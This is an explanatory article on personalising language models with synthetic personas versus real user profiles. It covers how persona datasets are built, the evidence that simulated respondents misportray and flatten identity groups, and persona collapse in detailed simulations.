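# Synthetic personas and individual user profiles in adapting language models, and whose preferences a model should serve

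## Background: how a language model is told whom it is serving

Personalising a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, means adapting its answers to the person using it. Two people who type the same question may want answers that differ in length, tone or substance, and the question alone often does not show which answer each wants. Developers have two main ways to supply the missing context. They can give the model a persona, which is a short description of a person or type of person, often written by another model. Or they can give it information about the real user, such as an interview, earlier conversations or a record of the answers that user preferred. Researchers and companies also have models play the person described in a persona and respond to survey questions or product ideas. Much of the evidence on how well personas work comes from this kind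 of imitation, which limits how far it applies to assistants.

### From predicting text to answering people

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run it over billions of words and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token (a word or part of one) comes next. Each prediction depends on the preceding text. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is a likely word after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. Persona prompts use this property by putting a description of a person first, which shifts the probabilities of everything after it.

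A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts of this kind to fine-tune the model, or continue its training on a small, chosen set of examples. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers by predicting which one a contractor would prefer. Finally, the assistant generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the output of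 a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Training recipes have changed since, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes fine-tuning on examples and learning from preferences as the two core components. One common variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In another, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model makes the comparisons according to a written list of principles.

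An assistant that has no information about its user still reflects somebody's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Contractors who had produced no training data liked the resulting model about as much as those who had, but it was unclear how well it would suit broader groups of users or handle questions on which people disagree.

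### Where information about a user can enter

The easiest place to describe the user to a model is in its instructions. Most products put a block of text, the system prompt, before the conversation, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployed systems typically put their information about the user there. Because this leaves the model's weights unchanged, a developer can change the description between messages.

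Notes and past conversations soon grow too long to include whole in the prompt. With retrieval, software searches them for passages relevant to the current question and adds only those. Ziems and colleagues point out that a simple search matches keywords and can miss what the user needs, and that a new user has no stored material to search.

Training puts information about the user into the weights, or into extra numbers that developers fit alongside them. It takes a lot of data from the user and more computing, and it can overfit to incidental details of the user's history. A system can also adapt at the end, by generating several candidate answers and then selecting or blending them (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*). Blending cannot restore a view missing from all the candidates.

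### Five descriptions of one user

Ron, an imaginary user, is a 61-year-old retired bus driver in Leeds who wants to know how to lower his blood pressure. A developer could give the model any of the following.

| Description | What goes in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No information | The question alone | "How do I get my blood pressure down?" |
| Demographic profile | Ron's group attributes | "The user is a man of 61, retired, living in northern England." |
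| Synthetic persona | A portrait of no real individual, built from sampled attributes or written by a model | "The user is Geoff, a retired driver who likes his local pub, distrusts doctors and wants things kept simple." |
| Individual profile | Text drawn from Ron's own answers, interviews or conversations | "The user logs his readings in a spreadsheet and has asked for trial results without the pep talk." |
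| Learned user representation | Numbers fitted to Ron's recorded choices | 0.31, −1.07, 0.88, … |

The demographic profile is true of Ron, but also of a great many other men. The synthetic persona is longer but contains no more information about him, because the pub, the distrust and the wish for simplicity are all invented. One of these additions is wrong, since Ron wants the trial results. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that a plausible synthetic persona is not the same as an actual sampled respondent, and that generating many personas gives no estimate of how common such people are.

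An individual profile uses material that comes from the person. For *PRISM-X*, an experiment with 530 people from 52 countries, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o condense each participant's demographic details, stated wishes and rated conversations into a short profile. The prompt text averaged 581 tokens, compared with 175 for demographic details alone.

In the same experiment, the learned user representation consisted of ten "soft tokens" per user, which are strings of numbers placed in front of the prompt instead of words. The researchers fitted them to each person's ratings, so the tokens can capture preferences the person never put into words, but nobody can read them. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a component that predicts choices well does not necessarily correspond to any stable value or social group.

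The material mostly gets closer down the table to what one person has said and done, except for the synthetic persona. Closer material doesn't guarantee better answers, however.

### Imitating a person and serving one

A description of a person can tell a language model whom to play or whom it is serving. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the first use role-playing and the second personalisation. If the model is told to play Ron and is asked the survey question "How far do you trust doctors, from 0 to 10?", it succeeds when it gives the number Ron would have given. If it is told that Ron is the user and he asks about blood pressure, it succeeds when its explanation suits him.

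Language models have so far been poor at imitating individuals. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people who share the profile, but only 0.28 with the matched participant's answers. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. Part of the shortfall arises because the attributes account for only 19.2% of the variance in real people's answers. Even a perfect prediction of each profile's average would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.192) with individuals' answers, and both models fell below that.

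An assistant given the same descriptions might still serve those 14,000 people well. Many requests contain the information needed to answer them. Someone who needs help with a tax form needs the same form whatever a model would have predicted about his views on immigration. A user can also object to a bad answer and get another, while nobody corrects a simulated survey reply. Likewise, an accurate survey simulation doesn't show that an assistant would serve individual users well. A simulated sample can have the right average because its errors cancel out, but a user who gets a bad answer isn't helped by opposite errors in other people's answers.

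Kirk and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same people. Participants talked with four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant and ranked the models too. In aggregate, the simulated rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the human ones, but they matched less closely on single occasions. The simulator picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time when it judged the participant's own conversations, and 32% of the time when it judged conversations it had held itself. Chance would give 25%, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

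The part of the experiment that tested how well the models served participants went wrong for a different reason. After the first answer, participants picked the model whose prompt described them in 17.7% of cases and a generic model in 22.0%. Much of the difference came from length. The model with the description wrote shorter answers, and after the researchers adjusted for length, its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. A model can therefore score low on service for reasons that have little to do with whether its description of the user was right.

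Failures of imitation still matter. A model that plays retired drivers as distrustful of doctors may assume the same of a retired driver who asks it a question, and Ziems and colleagues name stereotype and caricature as risks of putting demographic details into a prompt. Errors can also reach users more directly. Some developers build persona training sets, in which a model plays synthetic personas and supplies the examples or judgements for fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues observe that academic researchers usually test personalisation methods on simulated users. In both cases, the assistant that real people get depends on how well a model imitated them.

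### Where personas came from

Personas are older than language models. They began in marketing as abstract portraits of customers, and the designer Alan Cooper popularised them in software design with his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Cooper had noticed that designers often have only a vague idea of their users, so they imagine people like themselves. An invented user with a name and goals gave them someone specific to design for.

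*Personas* (Pruitt and Grudin, 2003) describes how teams at Microsoft developed the technique. The teams started from market studies, filled out each character with interviews and field research, and added footnotes tying the character's traits to data. One character was Patrick Blakeman, a small-business owner. To choose between features, a team scored each one from −1 (harms the persona) to +2 (delights the persona) and weighted the scores by the share of the market each persona represented. Pruitt and Grudin warned against using personas to replace continuing research on real users. They also record that Cooper was willing to stereotype a character if that made it more credible, so making a persona believable could conflict with making it accurate even then.

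Chapman, Love and colleagues (2008), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information*, asked how many real people a persona describes. If attributes are independent and each has n equally common values, the share of people who match all of them is 1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × …, so the details that make a persona vivid also quickly reduce the share of people it describes. They estimated that five attributes with two to four possible values each would match about one person in 200. They then generated 10,000 random descriptions for each of six surveys, the largest with 10,307 respondents. With nine or more attributes, even a description at the 99th percentile for matches fit nobody in five of the six surveys. A careful designer may do better than a random generator, and an invented person can inspire good design without resembling anyone.

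Language models made it possible to question an invented person. Argyle and colleagues (preprint 2022, published 2023) took the attributes of real participants in large American surveys and turned each set into a first-person backstory, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican". GPT-3 then completed the text as that person. Given one conservative backstory and asked for four words to describe Democrats, GPT-3 produced "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". Human judges attributed 61.7% of the lists by real people and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to a human.

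Argyle and colleagues called a collection of such simulated respondents a silicon sample. Their method also offers a way to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not representative of the public. Let V be a vote and B a backstory. The overall share of each vote is the sum, over all backstories, of P(V | B) × P(B). Argyle and colleagues took P(B), the mix of backstories, from a representative survey and only P(V | B), the vote given the backstory, from the model. This works to the extent that the model gets P(V | B) right. They called that property algorithmic fidelity and stated that it does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual. Others went further and proposed replacing human participants. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, rejects this idea and lists the "essentializing"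 of identities among its fallacies. Lin holds that researchers must check simulated answers against data from people.

Developers could easily adapt this kind of text to describe the user. Instead of "answer as a retired driver", they could write "the user is a retired driver", which took only a few more tokens and no training. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) lists persona prompting among the established methods. It uses "persona" for the aggregated traits of a demographic segment, a famous or fictional character, and a description built from one individual's behaviour and preferences, so the term doesn't distinguish Geoff from Ron.

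A developer who decides to adapt a model to its users still has to work out which description captures a person, how much each step beyond a demographic profile adds, and whose preferences should count. Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone who claims to represent human preferences has to name the people whose judgements define success. Candidates include the user, the contractors who ranked the training answers, a social group and the population of a country. Their preferences can conflict even when the description of the user is perfect, for instance if Ron would like to hear that he can stop taking his tablets.

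## How synthetic personas are built and used to prompt and train models

A developer can invent one user like Geoff by hand, but creating thousands or millions takes a pipeline. Software samples attributes such as age, region and occupation, and a language model turns them into a description of a person. A model then plays that person and writes questions, answers them or picks the reply that person would prefer. Filters remove faulty records, and the developer uses the rest to test a product or fine-tune a model. Some projects skip or merge steps. Errors in early steps mostly carry through to later ones, because a filter can remove a bad record but can't add a kind of person the software never sampled.

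### Drawing the attributes

Ge, Chan and colleagues built Persona Hub, the best-known early collection, from web pages (*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, 2024). They showed a language model passages of text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A guideline on giving injections to children produced a paediatric nurse. To include people who leave little trace on the web, such as children and beggars, they asked the model who was in a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this six times. The nurse led to a chronically ill child, for example. After they removed near-duplicates, 1,015,863,523 personas remained, most of them one or two sentences long. The first public release contained 200,000.

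That is about 13% as many personas as there are people in the world, but the number doesn't show whom they represent. Ge and colleagues wanted variety in training data, and nobody had sampled the web pages to match a population. Removing duplicates also reduces a thousand near-identical bus drivers to one, so it is impossible to recover how common each kind of person is from the collection itself. *Polypersona* (2025) nevertheless took several thousand of these personas, restructured them and used them to produce synthetic survey responses.

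Other developers start from population statistics. The PERSONA testbed, which Castricato, Lile and colleagues released in 2024, used US census data to generate 1,586 personas. A model playing these personas produced 317,200 feedback pairs, 200 for each. Such personas can match the population's mix of ages and incomes, but a census doesn't record tastes or personality, so developers have to get those from another source.

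Even the recorded attributes can be combined unrealistically. Suppose 20% of a population is over 65 and 10% are students. If software draws the two attributes independently, 2% of the personas will be students over 65, far more than in the real population, even though the share of each group is correct.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, deal with this by mapping which attributes depend on which. MatrAIx is a system for testing products on simulated users, and its collection holds 8.3 billion records that share a list of 1,290 attributes. For a synthetic record, the software draws the attributes in order, so that it already has a persona's age when it draws an education level. The probability of a whole persona x is the product of one factor for each attribute:

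P(x) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The parents are the attributes that xᵢ depends on. To calculate a factor, the software takes the share of each possible value in the whole population and raises or lowers it to fit the parents. It then sets impossible values to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. For a North American whose first language is English, native proficiency in English becomes very likely, basic proficiency remains possible, and having no proficiency has a probability of zero.

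The researchers linked attributes on the map only where a source directly reported a relationship, so attributes with no connection vary independently, even if they are related in real life. They matched the released records to population totals on only four attributes: age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. Of the 999,847 records, 599,847 describe real people with their names removed. More than half of these come from Wikipedia biographies, and another 113,120 come from a survey of software developers. The synthetic records can offset an excess of one age group, but people with Wikipedia pages differ from the general population in other ways too.

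*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) generated 743,010 personas to rewrite chatbot conversations in many people's styles. In early versions, Swiss personas were most often watchmakers or software engineers, and those from eastern Europe and Asia tended to be farmers. The researchers therefore drew each persona's occupation from a list of 575, regardless of which of 177 countries the persona came from.

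That broke up the stereotyped pairings, but also the accurate ones, since countries do differ in how many of their people farm. This is sensible for exposing an assistant to nurses, farmers and bus drivers from everywhere, but it brings back the error that the MatrAIx map is meant to prevent when the aim is to estimate what the people of one country want. A developer could reweight the personas afterwards, but would need outside data on who does which job in each country.

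### Writing the life

A language model then expands the list of attributes. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a typical method, in which census data supply age, gender, education, occupation, country and income, and a model adds behaviour and psychology. The census attributes can match the population exactly even when the added ones don't. For example, a sample might contain the right number of retired drivers, but the model might wrongly make nearly all of them distrust doctors.

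Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how simulated opinions change as a model writes more of each persona. They produced about a million personas in tiers, from census attributes alone to free-form descriptions, and had models play them in simulated US presidential elections and opinion surveys. As the share of model-written text grew, the simulated opinions moved to the left and away from real results. The tiers all started from census attributes, so the added text is the likely cause. The descriptions were also unusually cheerful. The study used personas to imitate people, but its results also matter to developers who use such personas as judges.

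In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared personas written by language models with real people. They asked 126 people in the United States six open questions, such as what an average day was like, and collected 756 answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. Each model did this four times, given only the participant's race the first time and also their age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status the last time. This produced 1,512 personas (126 participants × 3 models × 4 versions).

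The most distinctive words in the human answers were ordinary ones such as "work", "people" and "like", whatever the writer's race. The models used words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "vibrant" more, and gave Hispanic personas an "abuela" (grandmother). Race stayed prominent even when the model had the full profile. The models' answers were also more positive than the participants'. On an automatic sentiment scale, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. The models' answers had more complex sentences but less diverse content than the participants' answers.

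Some of this difference may come from the instructions. The researchers gave the models prompts of the form "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", but asked people to describe themselves. A person given the first instruction might also mention race more often. Still, developers who use persona prompting write prompts of this kind, so they would get the same exaggerated emphasis.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) had participants compare ten AI-written personas with ten written by experts in human-computer interaction, who each wrote one and had little experience of writing personas. Participants could tell the two kinds apart, and found the AI personas clearer, more informative and more consistent, but also more positive and more stereotypical. Reviewers who check personas for clarity and consistency could therefore end up selecting the more stereotypical ones.

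There is also evidence in favour of richer descriptions. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes a generator of much more detailed profiles. Its simulated citizens' scores on the Big Five, a standard personality test, deviated 17% less from real national data than those of other model-simulated citizens, though most of the deviation remained. This is consistent with the election result, because a description can make personality scores more realistic and still push political opinions in one direction.

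Whether a persona's details are true of any real person matters more than how long the persona is. *Synthia* (2025) takes the details from the posts of real users of the social network Bluesky, which leaves the model less to invent, but the personas then reflect people who post on Bluesky. If a model has invented the details, later checks are unlikely to catch them, because a false life story can still be consistent. A developer would have to compare the story with data on real people who share the persona's attributes, and developers usually have a model write the story because they lack that data.

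### Answering and judging in character

A model can play a person once it has a description of them. For Persona Hub, Ge and colleagues had models guess what each persona might ask an assistant, or write a maths problem that fitted the persona. Adapting an assistant to its users requires data on their preferences, so for this purpose the model reads a persona, a question and two replies, and predicts which reply the persona would choose.

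A persona's description often doesn't determine which option the persona would prefer. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *FSPO* while building a persona training set of more than a million judgements. If a description doesn't mention food, for example, the model might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. In such cases, they had the model pick at random and add a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice next time. The remaining uncertainty fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, on a scale where a fair coin toss scores 0.69.

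The persona's choices are now consistent, but some of its tastes were first chosen at random. That may do no harm in training data, since real people with those tastes exist. However, nobody can use the finished data to learn what people of that age and region like.

Singh and colleagues also had each pair of replies judged in both orders and discarded judgements that changed with the order. This filters out a bias towards whichever reply comes first, but not a bias that is the same in both orders, such as always favouring simpler answers for older people.

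One model playing many people also gives them similar tastes. Developers can create more variety without personas by taking ten reward models that disagree about matters such as length, format and tone, and giving each simulated user a different weighting of the ten scores. Persona prompting produced preferences only about half as diverse. Nobody has matched the weights to real people, so the weighted users are not necessarily more lifelike, but the comparison shows how narrow a range persona prompts can produce. Filtering can widen that range only by discarding most of the data.

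Models usually follow explicit instructions about a persona. Li, Hao and colleagues tested ten behavioural traits in 400 trials, giving the persona either a trait or its opposite each time. A model judged that the persona's behaviour matched the description in 366 trials, or 91.5%. Results were weaker when the simulated users had to operate desktop or phone apps. Six of the ten traits met the researchers' standard there, which was at least four successes out of five with both the trait and its opposite, compared with nine in surveys, chats and websites.

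This measures how closely a model follows a persona description. A model that faithfully played a retired driver would score just as well even if the character resembled no real retired driver.

It is also unclear how much the rest of a long profile contributes. In another MatrAIx experiment, simulated users asked an assistant for a meal plan and said how likely they were to follow it. Among users played by GPT-5.5, none of the 82 attributes tested had a statistically significant association with the answers after correction for multiple comparisons, although empty nesters looked more willing than career changers (66% against 46%). A persona's level of trust did make a consistent difference in a task where trust was directly relevant, with the four trust groups ranking in the same order whichever of three models played them.

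### Filtering the results

Filters work best on errors visible in a single record, such as a missing field or a persona too young for its job. In PersonaFactory, a model that had not written any of the profiles scored each one for coherence, plausibility, realism and stereotyping. About 95% passed, and the model flagged 0.2% for more than trivial stereotyping.

The low figure may mean that separating occupation from region worked. But a judge that reads one profile at a time cannot easily detect stereotypes, because a profile of a Swiss watchmaker is unobjectionable unless a large share of the Swiss personas make watches, which is visible only across the collection. Doan and colleagues fixed that overrepresentation by changing how they drew occupations. A judge model may also have learned the same associations as the models it checks, in which case it will judge stereotypes to be plausible.

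Reviewers can check a persona's accuracy only if they have a source to compare it with. For MatrAIx, six people rated the quality of 100 profiles that a model had extracted from sources about real people, and they could compare each profile with its source. The average rating was 4.135 out of 5. Geoff has no source, so a reviewer can only judge whether he sounds believable.

### Personas as a test

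One argument for testing on personas is that it saves time and money. Li, Hao and colleagues point out that recruiting and scheduling people for a study can take weeks, while simulated users can return first results within hours. The developer can also test exactly the same group again after changing the product. Invented people have no privacy to protect, and the developer can give them combinations of traits that would be hard to recruit.

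Some uses of synthetic personas need little realism. If a simulated user with poor English can't find an app's privacy settings, the developer has probably found a fault worth fixing, however many such users there are. Estimating that 60% of customers would accept a price rise takes much more realism, because both the mix of personas and their answers have to be right. Marketers already use large sets of personas. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a collection of 1,031,732 invented buyers with 5,160,046 search queries. Li, Hao and colleagues recommend MatrAIx for screening before release, but say human studies are still necessary before anyone applies the conclusions to real populations.

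Researchers often leave out the information needed to judge whether synthetic personas are representative. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers that used synthetic personas in experiments, published at leading AI conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. Only 22 (35%) discussed whether the personas were representative, and 27 described their target only as the "general population". In 38 papers, the interaction was wholly artificial, such as telling a model that someone "is politically liberal and opposes increased military expansion", which users rarely say before asking a question.

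A paper that doesn't discuss representativeness may still have used a good sample, so the 35% measures reporting. But 21 of the papers used an existing persona dataset unchanged, which makes it easy to use a dataset built for one purpose as evidence for another. In a proposed checklist, Batzner and colleagues ask researchers to name the task, the population and the source of the personas, and to publish the full dataset.

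### Personas as training data

How much the errors matter in training depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Ge and colleagues used personas to generate 1.07 million maths problems and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on them. The resulting model solved 64.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, compared with 49.6% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. One persona, a driver for a moving company, prompted a problem about fuel consumption. Whether the persona resembles real drivers doesn't affect the arithmetic, because it is used only to vary the problems.

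PersonaFactory is closer to personalisation. Its software takes an existing conversation, rewrites the user's messages in a persona's style and generates new replies to match. The model that writes the replies is given the persona, but the stored training example leaves it out. An assistant trained on these examples therefore has to infer a user's style from their messages. Doan and colleagues report that models trained on the rewritten conversations did about as well on capability benchmarks as models trained on the originals, and adapted the style of their replies more closely to users.

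By a lenient measure, the rewriting kept the user's intent in 96.6% of conversations and adopted the persona's style in 67.1%. By a stricter one, roughly one message in four added, lost or changed part of the request. The personas' styles can also carry stereotypes, because the generator was told to derive them from age, education, digital fluency and native language. If it gives older personas clumsy typing too often, the assistant may learn to treat clumsy typing as a sign of age.

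FSPO, short for few-shot preference optimisation, goes further and trains a model to work out what an individual wants. Each synthetic user serves as a practice case. The model sees a few of that user's choices between two replies, then has to predict the user's choice on a new pair. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its average error across all users:

minimise over θ: E over users [ loss(θ; new choice | N earlier choices) ]

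Here θ stands for the weights and E for the average. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so N choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, or 256 if N is 8. In one version, the model writes a description of the user from these choices and then uses it to write a reply. After training, a real person can supply the choices without further changes to the weights.

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on synthetic personas helps a model serve real people. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on judgements from 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, region and gender they used. They then recruited 50 participants, who made some choices of their own before comparing replies to 11 new questions. Participants preferred the personalised reply to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on varied replies from the same dataset 72.3% of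 the time.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from knowing the user. Among synthetic users, FSPO beat the original model 82.6% of the time, but ordinary preference training with the same loss function beat it 72.4% of the time. A large part of FSPO's advantage there could therefore have come from replies that were better for everyone. The human study did not include the model trained the ordinary way, so the two effects can't be separated there. The researchers' significance test also assumed that choices were independent, although each participant made several.

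The idea that training on synthetic users can transfer to real ones comes from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many varied simulations so that the real world falls within their range. For FSPO to work in the same way, the synthetic users have to vary enough to cover real ones, and their choices have to be consistent with one another in similar ways. Singh and colleagues worked on both. They asked for several viewpoints on each question and used several models to write the replies, which reduced the average similarity between replies from 0.94 to 0.71. They also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because the model needs some overlap to apply what it learned from one user to another. If real people disagree more sharply than this process allowed, the model was trained on users who were too similar.

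The study also used favourable topics, keeping to harmless questions, such as travel preferences, and leaving out personalisation by values. Singh and colleagues also report benefits on PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences that covers values, but the 50 participants did not judge replies personalised in that way. Stereotyped personas could do more damage when values are involved, because in the election and survey experiments model-written descriptions differed most from real people on political and moral opinions.

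Unlike persona prompting, FSPO starts from the user's own choices, which provides a safeguard against stereotyping. If Ron picks the reply with trial results over the one with encouragement, that choice is evidence against treating him like Geoff. The safeguard weakens if nearly all the older men in the training data had the same tastes, because the model could then use Ron's choices to infer his age and fill in the rest from the stereotype. A better test would recruit people whose preferences are unusual for their age and region, and compare FSPO with an equally well-trained model given no information about them.

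## How identity labels misrepresent and flatten groups

Many persona prompts describe a person with little more than an identity label, such as "a Black woman" or "a person with impaired vision". A model that relies on such a label to speak for a group can go wrong in at least four ways. These errors have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others, though people tend to call them all stereotyping. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that imitate people, not from assistants that serve them.

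### Four errors and two ratios

A model may describe a group as outsiders see it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, call this misportrayal. When they asked GPT-4 what a person with impaired vision thinks about immigration, it wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might imagine that answer, but someone with impaired vision has no particular reason to mention their sight when discussing immigration.

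Flattening means showing less variation within a group than there is. Exaggeration means showing larger differences between groups than there are, and a model can do either without the other. Essentialising means treating an identity as a fixed nature that explains what its members think. Someone can make this last error even when their figures are accurate. For example, a survey might correctly show that retired drivers trust doctors less on average than retired teachers do, but a developer who concluded that distrust is part of being a driver would still be essentialising.

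Anyone who has human answers to compare with can measure flattening and exaggeration as ratios:

F = the model's spread within a group ÷ the human spread within that group

E = the model's gap between two groups' averages ÷ the human gap

Spread means the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers lie from their average. Both ratios equal 1 when the model is right. An F below 1 means flattening. An E above 1 means the model exaggerates the gap between groups, an E between 0 and 1 means it understates the gap, and a negative E means it reverses the gap's direction.

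Suppose four retired drivers and four retired teachers rate their trust in doctors from 0 to 10, and a model then answers for both groups.

| | Retired drivers | Retired teachers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 4, 6, 8 (average 5) | 4, 6, 8, 10 (average 7) | 6 |
| Model | 2, 3, 4, 5 (average 3.5) | 7, 8, 9, 10 (average 8.5) | 6 |

The model's overall average exactly matches the people's, but within each group the standard deviation is 2.24 for the people and 1.12 for the model, so F is 0.5. The gap between the groups is 2 points for the people and 5 for the model, so E is 2.5. If Ron is the driver who answered 8, he trusts doctors more than two of the teachers do, but in the model's answers every teacher trusts doctors more than every driver does. You can't see the problem in the spread of all eight answers together either, because it is 2.4 for the people and 2.7 for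 the model.

Some researchers instead measure the share of variation in answers explained by group membership, which is the variance between the groups divided by the total variance. That share is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 17%, for the eight people and 6.25 ÷ (6.25 + 1.25), or 83%, for the model.

### Why a label might mislead a model

Wang and colleagues attribute the outsider's view to models' training text. Web pages seldom identify their writers. A blind woman writing about tax policy usually has no reason to mention her sight, so her words aren't linked to the label "blind". The label appears mostly where someone is discussing blind people, and that writer may well be sighted. A model prompted with the label produces the kind of text that tends to follow it. If this explanation is correct, misportrayal should be worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. Wang and colleagues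 suggest that these groups include White people, who rarely remark on their own race, and non-binary people and people with impaired vision, because so much public discussion is about them.

They attribute flattening to the pretraining objective, on the ground that it favours the likeliest text. That can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 70% of a group's texts answer yes to some question and 30% answer no, and the model gives yes a probability of p. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

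−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This loss is 0.61 when p is 0.7 and 1.39 when p is 0.99, so the objective penalizes a model for giving the minority answer too little probability. A model that had learned the probabilities perfectly and sampled its answers from them would answer no 30% of the time.

Something else must therefore remove some of the variety. The texts may be less varied than the people, and reinforcement learning may also contribute. If "yes" scores even slightly higher than "no", a model gets the highest average score by always answering "yes", and only an added penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model limits this. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this kind of training a plausible but unproven cause, since all the models they tested had already been trained this way.

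A label also leaves out almost everything about a person. A hundred women would draw on different experiences to answer a question, but a model asked a hundred times to answer as "a woman" receives the same prompt each time. It has to fill the gaps from its associations with the word, and the strongest are likely to be with a prototype, the member of the group people most readily think of. Its answers would then vary less than the women's and exaggerate how much women differ from other groups, because a prototype consists largely of whatever sets the group apart.

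### Comparing models with outsiders

Wang and colleagues had people imitate the groups as well as models, to distinguish an outsider's view from an ordinary mistake. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. Members of each group answered as themselves, and outsiders answered as they thought a member would. The researchers then told four models to "Speak from the perspective of" someone with that identity "living in America". The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, all in the versions available in the summer of 2023. For each identity, the members, the outsiders and each model gave 100 answers to each question.

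The nine questions varied in how much identity should matter. One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Two asked about political topics on which the groups were especially likely to differ. Three asked participants to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively, and three tested how wide a range of ideas the models could produce. Participants answered in their own words, because multiple choice can hide how people express a view.

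The researchers first removed words such as "woman" from the answers so that the label itself could not affect the result. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far each model answer was from the most similar answer by a group member and from the most similar answer by an outsider. They also used five other measures, based on shared wording, average similarity and ratings on a five-point scale.

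The question about life in America gave 24 comparisons for each group, from six measures and four models. The model was significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The political questions gave 48 comparisons for each group, and the model was significantly closer to the outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. The judgements about messages showed no such effect, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers there.

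Misportrayal thus varied by group and question, which is consistent with the explanation that it comes from who writes about whom. But that explanation was partly based on the same results, and the 24 comparisons are not fully independent because sets of six use the same answers.

Flattening was much more widespread. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. One human participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Wang and colleagues argue that flattening especially harms groups that others have long portrayed as all alike, and that misportrayal continues a history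 of people speaking for disabled people without asking them.

### Detailed personas that behave alike

If models flatten groups because a label contains too little information, a longer description should help. Xiao and colleagues tested this with 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, including age, income, religion, hobbies, medical history and personality. They combined the attributes at random and removed impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, but deliberately kept unusual ones. Eight models each played every persona, taking a 44-question personality test, rating 131 moral dilemmas and introducing themselves in character. For the personality test, the researchers also had answers from 2,058 Americans for comparison.

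The result is called persona collapse, meaning that different personas end up behaving alike. One measure, coverage, treats each human participant's 44 answers as a point in space, with a sphere around it that reaches to a nearby participant. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona, and it ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the models. Another measure estimates how many independent ways neighbouring sets of answers vary, which came to 14.4 for the human participants. Even the model with the best coverage, Qwen3-4B, reached only 7.3, so its personas were spread widely but varied in fewer ways. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped, so a collection of billions may not supply the missing variety either.

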